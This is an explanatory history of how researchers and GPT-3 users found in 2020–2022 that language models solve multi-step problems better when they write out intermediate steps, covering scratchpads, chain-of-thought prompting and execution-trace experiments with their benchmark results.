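# Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting: how language models were found to reason in steps, 2021–2022

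## What language models could and could not do in 2020

Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting are two ways of making a language model write intermediate steps before it answers. A scratchpad holds intermediate results, usually in a fixed format that the model learned in training. A chain of thought consists of reasoning steps, usually in ordinary language. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that models that failed multi-step problems when they gave only the answer often solved them when they wrote the steps first. In many cases, the researchers had changed only the prompt and had not retrained the model. The finding surprised people because of what they had seen models fail to do since 2020, when OpenAI presented its model GPT-3.

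### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Kevin Lacker, an early user of GPT-3, described its whole operation in the blog post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*: "given some text, guess what text comes next". The text enters the network as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks, and each token corresponds to a number in a fixed vocabulary. If the tokens of a text are X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, the model treats the probability of the text as a product:

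P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

A language model only has to estimate how likely each token is, given the tokens before it. To generate text, a program gives the model the text so far, picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

A language model produces each token in one run of the network, called a forward pass. During a pass, the text goes through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, each working on the output of the layer below. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the model therefore cannot adjust the amount of computation to the difficulty of a problem before it produces an output. A longer prompt takes more computation in total, but the number of successive layers stays the same, and a hard question may be no longer than an easy one.

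Addition illustrates the difficulty. The sum of 445 and 554 is 999, but 445 and 555 add up to 1000, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the result. A pupil working on paper starts from the right and writes down each carry, whereas a model that answers at once writes from the left and has to work out every carry in the pass that produces the first token of the sum.

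A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, distinguished several ways of using the model. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction or a question. In few-shot use, it also contains solved examples, called exemplars. The paper's experiments typically used between 10 and 100, as many as would fit in the model's input. In what later authors called standard prompting, each exemplar shows a question and its final answer, and the model likewise gives a final answer straight away.

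None of this changes the model's parameters, the numerical values learned in training. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on examples of one task, usually thousands or more. In 2020 fine-tuning was the normal way to get a good score, and it required a new dataset for every task. Model size is usually measured in parameters. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and "GPT-3" without qualification means the largest.

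### The tests

Most of the later work on written steps used a small set of benchmarks, some of which did not yet exist in 2020. The best known is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) because even the largest models did poorly on such problems. The problems take 2 to 11 steps to solve, according to *TinyGSM* (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example of this type of problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many does he have now?

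MultiArith is an older and easier set of multi-step problems. It comes from *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (2016), which presented a method for handling all four basic operations together. In a typical problem of this kind, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the solver must work out how many it has left.

SVAMP is a set of elementary math word problems, such as how many pens Jack has left after he gives 3 of his 8 to Mary. The problems vary in structure to keep models from succeeding through surface patterns. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021) tested three models trained on older collections, and the best solved 43.8% of SVAMP. The paper also tested models on problems with the question deleted and only the story left. The models still produced some of the expected answers, about half as often on SVAMP as on ASDiv-A,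 one of the older collections. A good score on the older collections was therefore weak evidence that a model had understood the question.

Commonsense benchmarks test background knowledge and the ability to draw inferences from it. To build *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) took groups of related concepts from a knowledge base and had crowd-workers write questions that only one concept in the group would answer. The benchmark has 12,247 multiple-choice questions. One is where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the choices are a race track, a populated area, a desert, an apartment and a roadblock. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, such as "Would a pear sink in water?", whose wording does not reveal the reasoning steps. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced StrategyQA, calls a question implicit if describing the reasoning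 requires content words that the question lacks, such as "density" for the pear question.

Wei and colleagues added toy tasks that require almost no knowledge. In last-letter concatenation, the model must join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, Maybelle flips it, Shalonda does not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up.

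### Where GPT-3 failed

Brown and colleagues tested arithmetic with 2,000 random problems per task and counted only exact answers. With exemplars in the prompt, GPT-3 scored as follows:

| Task | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 48 + 76 | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 512 + 389 | 80.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 5,120 + 3,894 | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition | 51,207 + 38,946 | 9–10% |
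| Two-digit multiplication | 24 × 42 | 29.2% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers | 6 + (4 × 8) | 21.3% |

The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and other arithmetic problems less than 10% of the time. Examples in the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy on four-digit addition from 4% with none to 14% with one and about 25% with many.

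To check whether the model was calculating or recalling sums it had read, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model's wrong answers also included failures to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was trying to calculate. However, the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy in arithmetic is closely correlated with how often the numbers occur in text, so familiarity with the numbers seems to have helped even when the exact sum was not in the training data.

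Part of the trouble came from how text is split into tokens. GPT models encode one- and two-digit numbers as single tokens, as the blog post *bpe blues +* documented, but break long numbers into pieces in ways that are hard to predict. Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented with GPT-3 from June 2020, argued in *gpt 3* that this encoding hurt its performance on a variety of tasks. The encoding probably also explains why no GPT-3 model could spell a word backwards, since the network does not receive the letters inside a token separately.

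Tokens cannot fully explain these failures, though. The problems in the last two rows of the table use numbers of at most two digits, and GPT-3 still got most of them wrong. Like long addition, they require one result before the next step can begin. Nye and colleagues attributed such failures, and models' trouble predicting the output of code, at least partly to having to answer in one forward pass.

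In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. Its average accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical subjects that rely on calculation. GPT-3 could complete the mnemonic for the order of operations, but it continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Hendrycks and colleagues speculated that it learned facts more easily than procedures.

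The researchers ended every prompt with the word "Answer:" and scored the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D. So the model had to finish a physics calculation in a single pass, without writing down any intermediate results.

### Scale and reasoning in Gopher

GPT-3's arithmetic had improved sharply between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it was natural to hope that a still larger model would learn to reason. In *Scaling Language Models* (December 2021), Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues reported on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. They had also trained five smaller models on the same dataset for the same number of tokens, which let them separate the effect of scale from that of data. Across 152 tasks, they compared Gopher's results with the best from the smaller models, which had up to 7.1 billion parameters.

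Gopher outscored smaller models on most tasks, by more than 25% in relative terms on 79 of them and by a smaller margin on another 57. On a reading-comprehension test for high-school pupils, accuracy rose from 30.6% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model to 71.6% for Gopher. Scale helped much less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. Gopher did worse than a smaller model on high-school mathematics, abstract algebra and a task about the order of events. Rae and colleagues concluded that for certain kinds of mathematical and logical tasks it was "unlikely that *scale* alone will lead to performance breakthroughs".

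The experiment showed only that a model some forty times larger was little better at answering reasoning questions immediately. Apart from tests of plain text prediction, Rae and colleagues scored every task by the probability that the model gave to each listed option, so Gopher, too, could not write anything down first. They also noted that the smaller models were already fairly strong on common sense, which left less room for improvement. Wei and colleagues cited the experiment a few weeks later as a reason to look for something other than size. At least one of the tests later proved not to require a large model. *TinyGSM* reported in 2023 that a fine-tuned model of only 1.3 billion parameters reached 81.5% on GSM8K, with the help of a second model that chose among its candidate solutions.

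### What observers concluded

Many commentators, most prominently the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, read the failures as evidence about the nature of the models. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) gave GPT-3 short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." They argued that the model learns correlations between words "and nothing more". Their full set of 157 tests produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, a more even record than the article's examples suggest. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran 80 of the examples on a newer version and found that the share of successes had risen only from 45% to 50%.

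In their paper *GPT-3*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti reported that the model was not designed to pass tests in mathematics, semantics or ethics, and dismissed the idea that it marked the beginning of general artificial intelligence. A reply, *Imitating Imitation*, objected that their mathematics test targeted a known weakness, calculation with numbers of more than four digits. Lacker, quoted on the website Mind Matters (2020), knew of no neural network that had learned from data to add or multiply numbers with many digits. Even Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure text prediction would at some point reach limits.

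Branwen took the opposing view, that GPT-3's failures might come from the prompt rather than a lack of knowledge. "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," he wrote in a July 2020 tweet, which a reader copied into the MetaFilter discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020). He added that nearly every time GPT-3 had failed him, he had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

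Marcus and Davis had anticipated the objection that a different prompt might work. They showed that GPT-3 answered their grape juice problem correctly once they recast the story as a choice between "dangerous" and "safe", but replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will succeed. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but it does not establish that GPT-3 lacked the ability. A correct choice between two options is also weak evidence that GPT-3 had it, and someone who already knows the answer can keep rewording the prompt until the model gets it right. To settle the matter, researchers needed a change of prompt that they could fix beforehand and apply to a whole benchmark.

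Branwen was practicing elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one. By the end of 2022, researchers took the possibility he had raised seriously. In *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Huang and Chang (2022) allowed that models might do poorly on multi-step problems because researchers had failed to explore what the models could do. Prompting models to write out their steps raised another problem, because a model can write a plausible argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

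## GPT-3 users who made the model work step by step, 2020–2021

Some of the first people to get GPT-3 to write out its steps were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types what a character does or says and a language model writes what happens next. In the summer of 2020, the game's new paid version ran on GPT-3. OpenAI was still limiting access to the model, so many people tested it through the game.

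### Characters who explained their arithmetic

In July 2020, players on the anonymous message board 4chan discussed a way to get correct answers to math problems. Alex Reisner described this in *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning* (The Atlantic, April 2026). According to Lara Translate's summary of the article, *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, the players asked a character in their game to solve a problem and explain it step by step. The model solved it and wrote the explanation in the character's voice. One poster thought this made sense because a model built on human language should respond best when addressed like a person.

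Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a list of links on the subject, identifies two of the characters as Holo, the wolf goddess of a Japanese novel series, and Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, who did arithmetic. The directory also lists two tweets that kleptid posted on July 17, 2020. In one, kleptid reported that teaching GPT-3 a brute-force loop, which tries and checks candidate answers one at a time, "also seems to work".

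The characters probably helped because they changed the most likely continuation. A bare sum is most likely to be followed by a number, whereas a scene in which a clever character agrees to explain the sum is most likely to be followed by an explanation. The model can then use a subtotal from one sentence in the next instead of doing the whole calculation in one forward pass.

The story could also distract the model from the task. Another player told an old mathematician to explain how to balance parentheses and to put the explanation in a notebook. The model wrote that the notebook "contains everything you could want to know about basic math", which fit the story but did not balance the parentheses.

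Players also could not always be sure which model they were testing. On August 2, 2020, AI Dungeon's developer Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned that the game was a poor test of GPT-3's general abilities. When a player started a game from a custom prompt, the first output came from GPT-2, an older model less than a hundredth the size. The developers did this to keep people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on text adventures wrote nearly everything else, but it read only the last thousand or so tokens. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020) added that players had to turn on GPT-3 in the settings.

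Walton's warning matters most for short tests. Someone who typed one question into a new game and posted the reply may have been posting GPT-2's output. A long exchange with a character came mostly from GPT-3 if the player had chosen the right setting. Training on adventure stories is unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic.

### Robertson's list

The same month, Zachary Robertson described a more deliberate attempt in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a major topic. He showed how to make GPT-3 add up the items in a list. Amplifying a model here means combining several copies of it, each doing a small part of a task that is too hard for one copy.

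Robertson used recursion, a method that reduces a problem to a smaller version of itself. For example, the sum of a list is its first item plus the sum of the rest, so the sum of 4, 7 and 2 is 4 + (7 + (2 + 0)), or 13. A solver only has to repeat two small operations, taking the first item and adding it to a total, until the list is empty.

Robertson first asked GPT-3 how to sum a list recursively and said that the answer had two steps. GPT-3 replied that he should take the item from the first step, put it into the second, and "Repeat until you run out of items!" The text continued with a second speaker, labeled B, who objected that recursion was impossible because there were no items left to add. Only the instruction to repeat resembled a usable method. When Robertson asked for more detail on step 1, GPT-3 failed to explain it properly, but it recovered after more prompting.

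He then wrote separate prompts for two instances of GPT-3. One returned the first item of the list, and the other kept the running total. The instances had no connection with each other, so Robertson had to pass the numbers between them. The work divided as follows:

| Part of the work | What Robertson supplied | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | Recursion, in two steps | A vague plan and an objection to it |
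| Repairing the plan | Follow-up questions | A failed explanation, then a better one |
| Taking the first item | A prompt that repeated the operation | The item, reliably |
| Adding to the total | A second prompt, with corrections | Correct small sums, errors in large ones |
| Running the procedure | Transfer of numbers, two retries after non-answers | Each separate result |

Robertson did much of the planning and all of the coordination, and GPT-3 contributed mostly by carrying out small operations. He acknowledged in the comments that finding the right prompts was "not trivial" and that he had almost quit several times. The first version of his post did not mark which words were his, and he added the marking after a reader complained that they couldn't tell.

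Another reader pasted the opening question into a new custom game and got a different plan, which was to count the items, find the one at the top of the list and then use a function called recursive_sum(). Robertson replied that the reader might have given up too quickly, since the model could be taught over several exchanges. Another possible explanation, based on Walton's warning, is that the only reply the reader got came from GPT-2, because it was the first output of a custom game. The muddled plan at the start of Robertson's own transcript may also have come from GPT-2.

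### Internal monologues

Other users kept the idea of a character but separated what the character thought from what it said. A user called blixt, whose 2020 post is listed in Branwen's directory, found it helpful to have GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses. The parentheses let the model write intermediate thoughts without making them part of the spoken reply. These thoughts can influence the reply only if the model writes them first, since any written afterwards can only justify an answer it has already given.

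Two users tried parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. One invented a notation that made GPT-3 process the digits two at a time, and reported that it almost got the answer right. The other took the idea from an AI Dungeon example in which characters discussed math in simple language. This user found that defining parity was not enough. The prompt also had to explain how to calculate it by counting the 1s, and even then the model got somewhat confused.

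At least one user recorded a score on Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on it in the tests by Brown and colleagues. The directory lists a 2020 entry by a user named Brockman titled "Word in Context: Agent and Agent Clarification (69% Dev)". The 69% is a score on the benchmark's development questions, 19 points above chance. This result supports Branwen's view that a low score might be due to the prompt. It is weaker evidence about written steps, because a single score doesn't show how much the clarification helped and how much the rest of the prompt's wording did.

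### A sentence that could follow any question

In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell turned the users' practice into a general proposal in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argued that GPT-3 did badly on some tests partly because it had to answer immediately, without the scratch paper a person could use. They knew of demonstrations in which GPT-3 had solved math problems in steps, but a person had guided the model through the procedure, which would be impractical for a benchmark of thousands of questions.

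Their solution was a "metaprompt", a general phrase that leads the model to write its own instructions for a problem. GPT-3's training data contained many worked procedures, so the model might need only a signal to produce one. One of their metaprompts was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." It contains no exemplars or hints about the method, and the person who adds it need not know the answer. Such a phrase was later called a trigger sentence.

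Letting the model write freely made tests harder to mark, because the marking program had to find the answer somewhere in the text. Reynolds and McDonell proposed an early form of answer extraction, in which a program would interrupt the model and insert the words "Thus, the correct answer is". The program would measure the probability the model assigned to those words as a continuation at each point in the text, and insert them where it peaked.

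The published demonstrations of their sentence about splitting the problem into steps were unimpressive. One gave GPT-3 the function f(x) = x × x and asked for f(f(3)). Since f(3) is 9, the correct answer is f(9), or 81. Prompted with the sentence, GPT-3 wrote that f(3) was 9 but still answered 27.

Another demonstration used a multiple-choice analogy from a college entrance test. GPT-3 had to find the pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". The right answer was "fledgling" and "experience", since a fledgling lacks experience as a braggart lacks modesty. GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan and followed it, but described each pair in nearly the same words and chose "invalid" and "malady". Reynolds blamed the repetition, which had set a pattern that the model continued instead of distinguishing between the pairs. With a different metaprompt, "To solve this problem,",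 GPT-3 chose correctly, though Reynolds suspected that it would have failed if the right pair had not been listed first.

The sentence failed on both questions that had a known answer, but it later proved to be a good prompt. In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues measured 72.2% accuracy with it on MultiArith, using a later version of GPT-3. A few transcripts can mislead people about whether a method is useful.

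### Who came first

Players on 4chan were making GPT-3 work step by step in July 2020, about eighteen months before Wei and colleagues at Google published their paper on chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. Reisner's headline credits the players with inventing AI reasoning, and the claim has spread with the wrong dates. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* and AI Prompt Packs both date the players' work to 2022, and Nolan also dates the Google paper to January 2024.

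The players therefore have a good claim to have noticed early that GPT-3 could solve some problems by explaining them when prompted to do so. Lara Translate describes them as among the first people to see this. That is safer than calling them the first, because Kleptid and Robertson reported similar results within the same month, and others had been using GPT-3 through OpenAI since June without publishing everything they tried. Robertson described his idea as unoriginal and claimed only that he knew of no earlier implementation. By 2026 he was a doctoral student at Stanford and seemed to remember little about the post.

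Before GPT-3, Ling and colleagues had already trained a neural network to solve algebra word problems and explain the solutions, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). The new finding in 2020 was that a general model would do something similar when prompted, without training on worked solutions for the task.

The users' work reached researchers by at least one route. Reynolds and McDonell built on the informal demonstrations, and Kojima and colleagues later tested Reynolds and McDonell's sentence. The dates don't establish whether the players also influenced Wei and colleagues.

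"Invented AI reasoning" is also an overstatement because the phrase now covers today's reasoning models, which learn to write long reasoning through further training, usually reinforcement learning. Players of a text game had no means of training GPT-3. According to Lara Translate's summary of the article, it is doubtful that the models reason at all, and they instead imitate the worked solutions they have read. This dispute over how the steps work does not affect the players' claim to have noticed early that the steps could help.

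### What a transcript can establish

A transcript with a correct answer was evidence for Branwen's view that GPT-3 could do more than its failures suggested, but it did not show that the steps led to the answer, because the model might have answered correctly without them.

Retries make the comparison even less reliable. If a model answers correctly with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right 20% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 49% of cases with three attempts and 89% with ten. A user who compares one direct answer with the best of several step-by-step answers will see a large improvement even if the steps don't help. The same selection happens when hundreds of players try a trick and only those who succeed post a screenshot.

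A person who knows the right total can also help the model without meaning to, by asking it to look again only when it is wrong. The model would get no such signal in a test.

The later experiments removed these advantages. Wei and colleagues wrote their exemplars beforehand, tested models of several sizes on the same benchmark questions with and without written steps in the exemplars, and counted the wrong answers along with the right ones. This let them measure how much the steps helped on each benchmark, and they found that small models gained little or did worse.

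## Scratchpads: training models to write out intermediate results, 2021

In November 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the steps of a procedure in a scratchpad before giving the answer. They used a fixed written format instead of the characters and general phrases that GPT-3's users had used. Nobody had to guide the model through each problem, so the researchers could test it on thousands of problems. They used a family of Google models with 2 million to 137 billion parameters.

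### Programs the model could write but not run

That summer, several of the same researchers had tested how well language models could program. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark called MBPP, with 974 short Python problems for beginners. Each problem comes with a brief description, a correct program and three test cases, which pair an input with the right output. One problem asks for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, so the list 0, 1, 2, 6, 9, 11, 15 should give 3. The largest model, with 137 billion parameters, wrote working programs for 59.6% of the problems after seeing a few examples.

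Austin and colleagues then gave the model the correct programs and asked what each would return for a given input. The model was right 16.4% of the time when the prompt contained only the code, and 27.2% of the time when it contained two other test cases and no code. The best of the seven kinds of prompt combined code with test cases and reached 28.8%. Because two test cases only hint at an output that the code fully determines, the researchers concluded that the models were "in some sense not really 'reading' the source code". The model seemed to be guessing what a function of that kind would usually return.

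These figures overstate the gap between writing and running programs, because a writing problem counted as solved if any of 80 attempts passed the tests, while the model had only one attempt at predicting an output. Still, fine-tuning on execution problems raised accuracy to only 20.8% when the model was given just the code.

### The addition format

Nye and colleagues began with addition, for which they wrote out the method that children learn in school. They put spaces between the digits so that each digit became a separate token, which avoided the irregular splitting of numbers that had hampered GPT-3. In the training example for 29 + 57, the problem is followed by a marker that opens the scratchpad and then by four lines:

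| Line in the scratchpad | What it records |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The full problem. Finished digits will go after the comma, and the carry, C, starts at 0. |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 is the first finished digit and the carry is 1. The 9 and the 7 are gone. |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, which goes in front of the 6. There is nothing to carry and nothing left to add. |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry, 0, goes in front of the finished digits. |

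A second marker closes the scratchpad, and the answer, 8 6, follows. During training, the model learns to predict all of this text from the problem. During testing, it receives only the problem and must write the rest. Each line requires at most adding two digits and a carry.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) later compared a short scratchpad format, which lists only each digit of the answer and its carry, with a longer one that also states how many digits each number has and writes out every small sum.

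### Why a scratchpad should help

Nye and colleagues expected four benefits from scratchpads. One was that the model could do more computation on harder problems. For 29 + 57, it writes more than twenty symbols before the answer, and each takes at least one forward pass. A longer sum has a longer scratchpad and so gets more passes. Later theoretical work studied what this added computation makes possible in principle.

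The scratchpad also stores intermediate results. Once the model has written "C: 1", it can look back at the carry instead of keeping it in the network's internal activity. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, still classify scratchpads by this feature, describing a scratchpad as a working memory whose contents later steps can reuse and a chain of thought as a simple sequence of text. The difference is one of degree, since the model can look back at earlier text in both.

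Another expected benefit was that small errors would not build up. Some earlier neural networks carried out long calculations by passing internal numbers from step to step, and slight inaccuracies in those numbers could grow. Writing out each intermediate result removes slight inaccuracies, because the model must choose a definite token, such as a 6 or a 7. But if it chooses the wrong token, such as an incorrect carry, the later steps will use that error.

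Finally, people can read a scratchpad to see where the model went wrong. Nye and colleagues corrected their scratchpad formats this way, and in one experiment the correction raised the result from almost complete failure to the best score without fine-tuning.

### Addition and a control experiment

The addition experiment used models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned each with a scratchpad on 100,000 problems with numbers of one to eight digits and tested it on 10,000 others of the same lengths. They fine-tuned a second set of models on the same kind of problems with only the sums as targets. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad solved the task, while those trained on sums alone failed even at 1 billion parameters. The scratchpad also helped with numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training data.

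These results alone do not prove that writing the steps during the test helps the model. The scratchpad models also received more information in training, because each example showed them how to reach the sum. Perhaps they had learned addition better as a result and could have answered directly.

To test whether the extra information in training could account for the gain on its own, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to use the scratchpad and fine-tuned them again to give the sum immediately. These models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad, so the extra information was not enough, and the model apparently had to write the steps to benefit from them. However, the second round of training may have erased some of what the first had taught, and the test covered only addition.

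The information in the steps may still help a model learn to write them. In the abstract of a 2022 workshop version, Nye and colleagues suggested that training on intermediate steps gives a model an additional signal about how to extend small computations to larger ones. They also noted that a scratchpad requires the model to predict many more tokens, but each prediction is easier.

### Polynomials and small programs

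The next task was to calculate the value of a polynomial, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The scratchpad lists the value of each term, here −7, 7 and 5, and the model then writes the total, 5. Nye and colleagues used polynomials of degree three or less, with whole-number coefficients and inputs between −10 and 10, and tested the models on 2,000 of them. They gave the 137-billion-parameter model four examples in the prompt and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 other polynomials.

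They then returned to the problem of running code, beginning with small artificial programs made up of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, simple loops and if-statements. The scratchpad for a program is an execution trace, which lists each line in the order the computer runs it, with the values of the variables at that point. A line inside a loop appears once for every repetition. The 137-billion-parameter model either saw three example traces in the prompt or trained on 400 programs, and the test used 200 others.

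| Task | Method | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Few-shot, 137 billion parameters | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Artificial programs | Few-shot, 137 billion parameters | 11% | 26.5% (relaxed scoring) |
| Artificial programs | Fine-tuned, 137 billion parameters | 20% | 41.5% |

The relaxed scoring concerns the name of a variable. One test program takes a number called v0, adds 2, doubles the result and multiplies it by 1. For an input of 8, the model correctly wrote that v0 was 10, then 20, then 20 again. The last line of the trace should have called the final value "output", but the model still called it "v0". It made this mistake consistently, and its few-shot score under the original rule was roughly zero.

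Nye and colleagues therefore accepted answers that gave the right value under the wrong name. Changing the scoring after reading the model's output is usually a reason for caution, but it seems fair here because they were testing whether the model could work out what the program did, and the value still had to be correct. The fine-tuned models didn't need this allowance, and the scratchpad roughly doubled their score too.

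### Human-written programs

The hardest test used the programs in MBPP, which contain text, lists, library functions and other features of ordinary Python. Nye and colleagues first fine-tuned the 137-billion-parameter model on the 374 training problems. The model trained to use a scratchpad predicted all three of a program's outputs correctly for 5.1% of the test problems, compared with 10.3% for a model trained to answer directly. But the scratchpad model did slightly better on individual outputs, predicting 24.6% correctly compared with 22.0%.

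Traces of real programs are long and varied, so 374 problems may not have been enough to learn from. To get more training data, the researchers had the model write 80 candidate programs for each training problem. They ran the candidates on the original inputs, discarded those that crashed and kept about 17,000. Many did not solve their problem, but they could still be used for training because the computer had recorded what each program actually did.

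They later added two other collections. One had about 9 million examples of a single line of Python and its effect on the variables. The other had about 670,000 traces from CodeNet, a collection of programs that people had submitted to coding contests and exercises. The results were as follows:

| Training data | Method | All three outputs correct | Individual outputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP problems | Direct answer | 10.3% | 22.0% |
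| 374 MBPP problems | Scratchpad | 5.1% | 24.6% |
| With the model's own programs | Direct answer | 5.1% | 12.3% |
| With the model's own programs | Scratchpad | 17.3% | 35.5% |
| With single lines and CodeNet as well | Scratchpad | 26.6% | 46.0% |

Training on the model's own programs more than tripled the scratchpad's score and halved the score for direct answers. Austin and colleagues' earlier finding suggests why. A model that answers directly may rely on a function's name and the kind of input it receives. This often works for human-written programs, because a function called "smallest_missing" does return the smallest missing number. But the new data contained an average of about 45 programs per problem, and many of them probably shared a function name and inputs but returned different results, because some were wrong. Guessing from the name no longer worked, and the model could learn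 little from a single final output about which line had made the difference.

A trace avoids this difficulty. If a faulty program adds 1 where it should subtract 1, the trace still correctly shows what adding 1 does to a variable. Every line of a wrong program is therefore a valid example of how Python works, and one program may supply dozens of them. Nye and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but it is consistent with the further gain from the single-line examples, which contain no complete programs.

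The final comparison, 26.6% with the scratchpad and 10.3% with direct answers, needs two qualifications. First, the direct-answer model was not trained on the single lines or the CodeNet programs. The fairest comparison is between the models trained on the same 17,000 programs, which scored 17.3% with the scratchpad and 5.1% without it. Second, the model could write at most 512 tokens, and the researchers counted only the 212 of 500 test problems whose three correct traces fit within that limit. If the other 288 counted as failures, the scratchpad model would have solved about 11% of the full test. A direct-answer model could have attempted all 500, because its answers need very little space.

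When the output was correct, the trace usually was too. The best model reproduced the entire trace in 41.9% of cases and gave the right output in 46.0%, so in about 4% of cases it reached the right output through a trace with at least one mistake. This is easy to measure for program traces because a computer can supply the correct steps, but most reasoning in ordinary language has no such record to compare against.

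### Execution traces after 2021

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with far more data in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*. They traced about 300,000 Python functions on more than 1.5 million inputs and let the model work with up to 8,192 tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and tested it on CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The model predicted 49.3% of outputs correctly when trained to answer directly, and 78.7% when trained to use a scratchpad like that of Nye and colleagues. On MBPP programs with one loop inside another, the scores were 47.3% and 64.5%.

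The scratchpad's format still mattered a great deal. A compact scratchpad, which lists only the variables that have changed, raised the score on the loop programs to 77.4%. The original scratchpad did not help on some very long runs. For example, one function starts from a number, repeatedly halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. The model that used a scratchpad and the model that answered directly each got four of nine inputs right, all of them small numbers.

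Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had more success when the model kept only the current values and replaced them at every step. This version got eight of the nine right. On another function, a binary counter, it made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. It did somewhat worse than the original scratchpad on the short programs in CruxEval, largely because it had to count its place in a piece of text again at every step, whereas the full history showed its previous position.

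By September 2025, traces had become ordinary training material. A team at Meta trained a 32-billion-parameter model, described in *CWM* (2025), partly on traces of more than 120 million functions. In a trial with smaller models, adding traces to the training data raised the CruxEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. But learning what code does when it runs has so far helped models surprisingly little with writing it. In the same trial, the score for fixing bugs in real software went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Nye and colleagues had seen something similar in 2021. After training on all their traces, their model could write programs for 54% of the MBPP problems, compared with 62% before.

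The Meta team also compared formal traces with reasoning in ordinary language. After supervised fine-tuning, the large model scored 87.3% on CruxEval when it wrote a full trace and 83.3% when it reasoned in words. After reinforcement learning, reasoning in words scored higher, at 94.3% compared with 87.7% for the trace, although it used more than twice as many tokens. The final model scored 66.6% when it wrote neither. Others have built on the traces. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trained models to predict a program's next state after a debugger command, such as stepping into a function.

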